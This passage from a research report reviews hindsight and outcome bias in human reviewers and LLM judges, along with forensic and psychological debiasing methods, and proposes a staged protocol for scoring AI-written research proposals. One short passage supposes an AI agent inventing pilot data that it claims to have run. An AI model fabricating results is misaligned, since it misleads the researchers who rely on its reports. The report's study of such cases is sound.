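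Without the instruction, the models forecast the earlier events much more accurately than the later ones. The instruction closed 48% of that gap overall. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training text covers elections more heavily. Models trained to reason at length had larger remaining gaps than the others, although about 99% of their written reasoning mentioned nothing after the permitted date. A judge's written reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether it used a result it had learned.

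To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although DeepSeek was slightly worse on questions that neither could have known about. Other differences between the models may have contributed, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

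These models were forecasting rather than judging, but a judge that rates how good a forecast looked in advance needs to set aside the same knowledge. Deleting names and dates may not be enough either, since *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that models can recover identifying details from long anonymised documents.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

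If a model can't set aside what it learned, researchers can still test whether that knowledge affected its scores, for example by comparing scores for events before and after its training cutoff. In *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read companies' calls with investors and rate the mood from −1 to 1. One version of the prompt included a sentence saying that the researchers would use the rating to predict share returns. Cao and colleagues then calculated how much more the highest-rated fifth of companies returned each month than the lowest-rated fifth.

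| Prompt | Monthly return gap before the cutoff | Monthly return gap after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| States the purpose | 1.552% | 2.269% |
| Does not state it | 1.069% | 2.239% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 0.483 | 0.030 |

Stating the purpose improved the ratings only for months before the October 2023 cutoff, when the model could have learned the returns in training. If the extra sentence had made the model read more carefully, it should have improved the ratings for later months too. The return gap was larger after the cutoff with both prompts, so a researcher who used only one prompt would have found no sign of hindsight.

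The market changed between the two periods, although the method assumes that they differ only in what the model could have learned. The sample also ends in December 2024, little more than a year after the cutoff. Both prompts were tested on the same market, so this matters less for the difference between them, but the value of knowing the purpose could still depend on market conditions. The official cutoff may also be misleading, because a model may have learned little about the months just before it. *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit of 15 models, therefore measures where a model's knowledge effectively ends on the same task that the researchers want to test.

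Researchers could adapt the method to quality scores by having a judge rate AI forecasts of events before and after its training cutoff. Good forecasts come true more often, so even a judge with no information about the results should give somewhat higher scores to the forecasts that came true. If the link between scores and results is much stronger for events before the cutoff, the judge has probably used results from its training data. But the earlier events may have been easier to predict. Having a second judge with a later cutoff rate the same forecasts would help rule this out.

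### Raters trained only on older text

The other method compares current models with a model trained before the results existed. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings from GPT-2, a 2019 model, with ratings from current models on the same texts about American healthcare companies, dated 2018 to 2026. If hindsight explains the current models' success, their ratings should predict share returns better than GPT-2's before their training cutoffs, and this advantage should shrink afterwards. For returns one and three months ahead, the advantage was negligible before the cutoffs and did not shrink afterwards. The twelve-month results were inconclusive.

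GPT-2 is also a much weaker model, so it could do worse simply because it is less able to interpret the text. A gap between old and new raters is therefore weak evidence of hindsight bias unless it changes at the cutoff. Fu and colleagues also compared two raters whose training text predates 2020, to see how far raters differ when neither has been trained on how the companies fared from then on. They separately compared GPT-2 with a newer model that differed in size, type of training and how much of each text it could take in. They describe this as a comparison of two ways of representing text, not a controlled test of model generations.

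The gap may not be negligible for well-known events, because many of the companies were probably obscure and a model may have retained little about their share prices. The sample also contains hindsight, because Fu and colleagues collected the texts in June 2026 for companies listed at that time. Companies that had failed or been taken over by then are missing, and using an old rater can't correct for that.

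*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a stricter version of the method, using models trained only on text up to a fixed date, such as 1999. It recommends comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, which removes size as a confound. Such models are expensive to train and can use only text with a reliable date. They are also weaker than current models, so a hospital could not simply replace its judge with one.

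### Direct tests of hindsight and outcome bias

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) comes closest to Fischhoff's experiments. Models read 90 short descriptions of everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated the probability of each outcome. In separate sessions, they learned that one outcome had happened and estimated how likely it had seemed from the situation alone. Some prompts also told them to ignore the outcome.

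Jhang preregistered a test for a rise in the estimates, but those from GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash fell when the models were told to set the outcome aside. The lower statistical bounds on the average fall ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. Fischhoff's students, given a similar instruction, still overestimated by 9.2 points. The models may have overcorrected. Without the instruction, Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 points higher than with it, and those of Gemini's high setting were 0.9 points higher. Sonnet's estimates without the instruction could still be above or below its original ones, so the comparison doesn't show whether it has hindsight bias without a warning.

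Jhang lists other possible reasons for the fall, including the wording of the question and the models' possible familiarity with the situations, which are public. By contrast, Jhang cites work by Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found that knowing the outcome shifted models' judgements of clinical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias. Malberg and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hindsight bias.

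There is less evidence on outcome bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known faults of LLM judges, in which a judge overlooks errors in reasoning and considers only whether the final answer is correct. This resembles outcome bias, but the judge may have missed the error even without seeing the answer. To distinguish the two, researchers could remove the final answer and check whether the judge then finds the error. The outcomes of other cases can also influence a decision. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the recorded outcomes of past cases and the facts of those cases shifted a model's decision on a new case in opposite directions.

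None of these studies randomly assigned LLM judges to be told that a plan or diagnosis had succeeded or failed, then asked them how good it was when it was made. The multi-arm design for human reviewers would work for LLM judges with few changes. The post-only groups would be unnecessary because a judge in a new session has no first score to influence it.

### Which shifts resemble the human effect

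The LLM judges most closely resembled human reviewers in how they reacted to earlier scores. Like the medical faculty who saw invented scores from "other reviewers", most of them moved towards a number that contained no information about the work. In either case, the movement alone doesn't prove bias. GPT-4.1's reaction didn't depend on the size of the number, which suggests that the cause may not always be the same.

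Knowledge from training produces a similar error. Fischhoff's students could have estimated the probabilities before they read the ending, but a model that learned the result in training may never have existed without that knowledge, so there may be no earlier judgement for an instruction to restore. Researchers should treat this as contamination of the pre-context score and check for it even in a judge that shows no hindsight bias when a prompt reveals a new result.

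A judge that rejects a reference answer gives too little weight to what it has just read, which is closer to the opposite of hindsight bias. The improvement that Guerra and colleagues found when judges saw the correct answer is not a bias. These effects differ in both direction and size between models, so a company can't assume that a correction worked out for one judge, or for human reviewers, will suit a replacement judge.

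## Which review procedures reduce the bias

A company that wants fair scores for its AI system's work can try to change how reviewers think once they know the result, or it can control when they learn it. Psychologists have tested ways of changing reviewers' thinking since the 1970s, with mixed success. Forensic scientists have concentrated on timing.

### Warnings and instructions to ignore the result

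The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers to guard against the bias. Telling Fischhoff's students to ignore the ending did little to reduce their bias, and later experiments with mock jurors mostly had similar results. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. The city counted as negligent if the foreseeable probability of a flood was above 10%. According to *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, 24% of those who did not know whether a flood had happened thought precautions were necessary. Among those who knew it had happened, 57% found the city negligent, as did 56% of those who were also warned about hindsight bias.

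The wording of the instruction may matter. Michael Conklin reviews several such experiments in *I knew it all along* (2022), a law-review article with the same title as the dissertation described earlier. In one, mock jurors judged an auditor. Defining hindsight bias and telling them that jurors are prone to it had no effect. A longer version that also called judging the auditor by later information "certainly inappropriate and unfair" worked. Some jurors may have thought it fair to count the outcome until someone told them otherwise. But telling jurors in a patent case not to consider the inventor's solution failed.

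Conklin suspected that these instructions came too late, because the jurors had already read the case. He gave 132 online participants a short account of a prank that caused an old man's heart attack, or of a political rally after which supporters killed two congressmen. Half first read a warning that people overestimate the likelihood of things they know happened, and a request to view the facts as someone who did not know the outcome would. All participants then estimated how likely the defendant's behaviour had been to lead to injury. The average estimate was 41.9% with the warning and 56.0% without it (P = 0.0069). The difference was clearer for the prank (P = 0.018) than for the rally (P = 0.073).

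This result is promising, but nobody received the same warning after reading the case, so the experiment doesn't show that the timing made the difference. It also lacked a baseline estimate from people who didn't know about the injury. A baseline of 42% would mean the warning removed the bias, but a baseline of 50% would mean it made people overcorrect, as several language models may have done in Jhang's experiment.

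### Listing reasons for a different result

Another remedy is to have people work out how things could have gone differently. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes et al., 1988) tested this on 194 neuropsychologists, who read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some estimated the probability of each diagnosis without knowing the answer. Others learned that one diagnosis was correct and said what probabilities they would have given before they knew. Some in each group also had to write down a reason why each diagnosis might be right. Among those who knew the answer, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

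The exercise has been less reliable in legal cases. Conklin reports that it made no difference to practising state judges who evaluated an auditor's decisions, although a similar task, ranking the likelihood of alternative outcomes, reduced the bias in mock jurors. The neuropsychologists had the advantage of a case history that supplied the alternatives. A reviewer who learns that an AI system's research idea failed has to think up ways it might have succeeded, and if none comes to mind easily, the failure could seem even more inevitable.

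### Showing evaluators where others looked

Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* (2012) describes how a team there tried to give evaluators some of the original viewer's experience. One group of volunteers, the performers, looked at blurry photographs and guessed which contained people. Another group, the evaluators, estimated how many performers had guessed correctly for each photograph. Evaluators who had already seen a clear version greatly overestimated the performers' success.

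The researchers also tracked eye movements and found less bias when evaluators had looked at the same parts of a photograph as the performers. Showing evaluators where the performers had looked, as dots moving on the screen, reduced the bias. The researchers suggested recording doctors' eye movements as they read X-rays, in case a court later has to judge a missed diagnosis.

The method would apply fairly directly to a radiologist judging a colleague. The nearest equivalent for an AI system might be a log of the papers it retrieved or the files it opened, in the order it used them. Reviewers could see from such a log what the system had to work with, but not how difficult the task was, and the experiment provides no evidence that reading a log has the same effect as following somebody's gaze.

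### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic laboratories have a related problem. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, FBI examiners wrongly declared with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, list what went wrong: the examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each alone, they knew that Mayfield was on a watch list, and those who checked the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

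Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is a procedure meant to prevent such errors. Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed it in 2015 in a letter, *Context management toolbox*. For a fingerprint, it works as follows:

1. The examiner analyses the print from the crime scene before seeing any suspect's print.
2. She writes down her analysis and how confident she is in it.
3. She then receives the suspect's print and any other information she needs, in a set order.
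4. She may revise her analysis, within limits, and has to record what she changed and why.

The last step limits how much an examiner can change her first analysis. She has more freedom to change it if she called it tentative than if she was sure. These limits discourage examiners who have seen the suspect's print from reinterpreting a blurred ridge to match it.

In *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, Dror and Kukucka (2021) extended the procedure to decisions that do not involve comparing two samples, such as autopsies, and also sought to reduce inconsistency. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time.

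The expanded version orders information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance to the task. Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet on which a case manager rates each item from 1 to 5, with high ratings for information that is biasing, subjective or irrelevant. For a colleague's conclusion about the same print, they suggest 4 for biasing power, 3 for subjectivity and 5 for irrelevance, because a second examiner should reach an independent opinion. The examiner receives items with high ratings late or not at all. For example, a search of a fingerprint database returns candidates ranked by similarity, and a colleague can shuffle the list and hide the scores until the examiner has finished her first analysis.

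### Does the order of information help?

The most direct test, *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), found no benefit from delaying irrelevant details until after participants had used a risk scale. The 308 participants, most of whom had no experience of such work, assessed whether a man convicted of rape would reoffend. They filled in a short standard risk scale, learned its correct result, a below-average risk, and then decided how closely their own assessment should follow the scale. One group received only the facts needed for the scale, a second also read irrelevant details before using it, and a third read the same details afterwards.

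The irrelevant details biased the assessments. The data were about 23 times as likely if the details had an effect as if they had none. Delaying the details did not help. The data were 6.5 times as likely if the delay made no difference as if it reduced the bias.

Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride criticised the experiment, and Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. The critics objected that under LSU-E, laboratories should exclude irrelevant information, not supply it later. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance on what is relevant and usually see the whole file. The critics also pointed out that real experts never learn the correct result of the scale. This objection seems stronger, because the delay could have helped partly by letting participants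 use the scale before the irrelevant information influenced them, and giving everyone the correct result removed that benefit. Oberlader and Verschuere had wanted all participants to start from the same figure. They agree that experts might respond differently and that other parts of LSU-E, such as recording each change, still need testing.

*Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* (Dror, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger change in an experiment with people who investigate deaths. The 252 respondents, recruited through an organisation of medical examiners, judged four cases, each a death from a single gunshot. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs. Some respondents also received a story and scene photographs that suggested suicide, while others received versions that suggested homicide, either before or after the autopsy photographs. Respondents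 gave a verdict after each stage. The table adds up their final verdicts across the four cases.

| Story suggested | Seen first | Final verdicts of suicide | Final verdicts of homicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Autopsy | 94 | 5 |
| Suicide | Story | 59 | 20 |
| Homicide | Autopsy | 6 | 99 |
| Homicide | Story | 4 | 82 |

Judging the autopsy first did not stop the story from changing the final verdict. Before reading the story, the group in the top row gave 18 verdicts of suicide and 66 of homicide, and its final verdicts reversed that majority. Nearly half of the possible final answers are missing, so the exact proportions are uncertain, but the reversal is too large to be explained by who replied.

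The story's influence on the verdict isn't necessarily a bias, however. In one case, the homicide story said that police officers had opened fire on the woman, while in the suicide story they lost sight of her and then heard a shot. A pathologist who ignored that difference would be making a mistake. The procedure was still useful because respondents wrote down a verdict before reading the story, which lets us see how much of the final verdict came from the photographs and how much from the story. Locking a reviewer's first score of an AI output allows the same comparison, whatever happens to her later scores.

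### Objections to withholding context

Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, warn that an examiner trying to avoid bias can exclude the wrong information. The pathologist who carried out the autopsy on George Floyd chose not to watch the video of his arrest first, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point for an autopsy and should never be hidden, although a person's race might be. They suggest identifying which facts are likely to bias a verdict by imagining the case with those facts changed. For example, they ask whether anyone would have hesitated to call Floyd's death a homicide if the man kneeling on his neck had not been a police officer.

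*Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of research on crime scene investigation, concludes that it is still unclear how investigators could follow LSU-E at a scene. Someone also has to sort the information before the examiner sees it, and that person sees all of it.

### Forecasts collected before the results

In *Predict science to improve science*, the economists DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) recommend that researchers routinely collect experts' predictions before a study's results are known, to record how surprising the results are. Otherwise people judge a finding's novelty afterwards, when it may already seem obvious. The predictions also make it easier to value a study that finds no effect, because readers can see whether experts had expected an effect.

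*Forecasting the Results of Experiments* (DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt, 2020) describes a pilot in which 106 people made 772 predictions about three field experiments in Africa. One experiment was testing whether home visits by community workers led more households in Mozambique to have someone tested for HIV. The average prediction from 73 people was an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.27. If the experiment finds an effect of 0.05, these recorded predictions can be used to refute any later claim that experts had expected so small an effect.

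DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters would be enough for similar projects. They also found that the range of the response slider influences forecasts. People whose slider ran from −0.5 to 0.5 predicted an average effect of 0.12, while those whose slider ran from −1 to 1 predicted 0.21. Reviewers who score an output twice should therefore use the same scale both times.

The pilot tested how to collect forecasts but did not test whether having them reduces bias. A forecast, like a locked score, can correct only a false memory of what experts expected.

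### A protocol for AI-written research proposals

The following example combines these findings into a review procedure. Suppose an AI system has written 40 research proposals and a laboratory can carry out only ten. The laboratory recruits 20 reviewers, and four of them read each proposal. A coordinator who does not score proposals controls what the reviewers see.

| Stage | What reviewers receive | What they record |
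|---|---|---|
| 1 | An instruction to judge each proposal only by what was available when the system wrote it | Nothing |
| 2 | The proposal and the laboratory's requirements | A quality score, their confidence, a forecast and their main reason |
| 3 | A report on false references and overlap with earlier papers | Any change to the score or forecast, with the reason |
| 4 | The other three reviewers' scores and reasons | Any change to the score or forecast, with the reason |
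| 5 | One sentence giving the result of the experiment | A reason why it could have gone differently, then scores for "then" and "now" |
| 6 | The full paper | Any change to the "now" score, with the reason |

The coordinator locks the answers at the end of each stage. The forecast has to be about something an experiment can settle, such as the probability that the proposed method will beat the best existing one by at least two percentage points. The reviewers may know that an AI system wrote the proposals, but they don't learn which system or version until they finish.

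The order follows the LSU-E criteria. A report on references is relevant and fairly objective, so it comes early. Other reviewers' scores are more biasing, so they come late. The panel still sees them because another reviewer of a proposal may have noticed a real error, whereas a fingerprint examiner should never see a colleague's opinion. The panel receives the result without an explanation because a causal story can increase hindsight bias. The "then" and "now" scores at stage 5 are answers to the two questions described earlier.

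At stage 5, the coordinator gives the result to two of the four reviewers, chosen at random. The other two score the proposal again without seeing it and serve as the re-rating control. They can learn the result afterwards.

A reviewer who learns that a proposal failed may lower her "then" score because she has found a flaw in it. The coordinator can ask an expert who doesn't know the result whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. The request should also include some flaws that reviewers noticed in successful proposals, so that the expert can't infer the result from being asked. This procedure borrows from forensic laboratories, where a second examiner checks the first examiner's conclusion without knowing what it was.

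Different decisions call for different scores:

- To choose the ten proposals, the laboratory should average the scores from stage 3, when reviewers are better informed but still independent.
- It should use the same scores to report how good the system's ideas looked in advance, together with the forecasts.
- To decide whether to continue a project, it should use the result and the final "now" scores.
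- To decide whether a failed proposal was careless, it should start from the stage 3 scores and count only those later criticisms that the uninformed expert confirmed.
- To estimate the effect of the result on its reviewers, it should compare the change from stage 4 to the "then" score with the change in the control group.

### When to drop the blinding

Reviewers should have everything they need to understand the proposal before they start. If a proposal builds on pilot data that the AI system received, a reviewer who can't see the data can only judge how well the system writes. Reviewers also need to know what equipment is available and which safety rules the experiment must follow. The coordinator can ask whether the system had the information, or should have had it, when it wrote the proposal. If so, withholding the information makes the review worse, even if seeing it would also sway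 the reviewers.

The system could not have known the experiment's result when it wrote the proposal, so reviewers can usually score the proposal without it, unless the result reveals something about quality that they could not see. If an agent claims to have run a pilot and the full experiment suggests that it invented the pilot's numbers, the laboratory should show reviewers the result and the agent's logs, and ask for a new score. The locked first score then measures how convincing the false claim was.

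Blinding also fails when reviewers already know the result or can guess it. Some legal scholars have proposed splitting trials so that jurors decide on negligence before hearing about the injury. Conklin notes that experiments on this have had mixed results, and that jurors may assume an injury because there would otherwise be no trial. A panel that reviews only abandoned projects will make a similar inference. Organisers can mix in successful projects, or ask reviewers what they think happened and separately analyse the scores of those who guessed correctly. If an experiment turns out to be dangerous, everyone involved should hear about it at once, even if this affects the scores.

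### Costs, and the evidence for each step

If a reviewer needs 45 minutes to read and score a proposal, the 160 ordinary reviews would take 120 hours. If recording the extra answers at stage 2 takes five minutes per review, and stages 3 and 4 take five minutes each, the three stages add 40 hours. The coordinator might spend half an hour on each proposal, adding 20 hours. Second reviews of the ten proposals that the laboratory carries out would add another 20, at half an hour for each of 40 reviews. The total rises from 120 to 200 hours, plus a few for checking the flaws that reviewers report. A laboratory that can't spare the extra time could keep only stage 2 and withhold the results until reviewers have locked their answers, which would add about 13 hours of reviewers' time.

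Even the full protocol would reveal little about how biased this panel is. It produces only 20 score changes with the result and 20 without it. If the reviewers were as inconsistent as those at Duke, the comparison could reliably detect only an effect of about two points or more, which is twice the gap between good and bad endings in Rotterdam. A laboratory would have to combine several rounds to detect a smaller effect.

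Nobody seems to have tested the whole protocol. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the result until reviewers lock a score | Results changed doctors' ratings of other doctors' work | Inferred for AI proposals |
| Withhold other reviewers' scores | Invented scores changed medical faculty's ratings of proposals | Tested on proposals written by people |
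| Give the instruction first | Lower estimates in one online experiment | Tested on lay people, without an uninformed group |
| List a reason for a different result | Helped neuropsychologists but not judges | Tested in other fields, with mixed results |
| Supply context in a set order | No benefit for the final judgement in the risk assessments | Tested on lay people, and disputed |
| Record a reason for every change | Giving reasons did not shrink the gap among the Rotterdam supervisors | Untested as part of LSU-E |
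| Collect forecasts | The pilot produced precise averages | Tested as a record, not as a remedy |
| Have an uninformed expert check new flaws | Forensic laboratories use blind checks | Inferred from forensic science |
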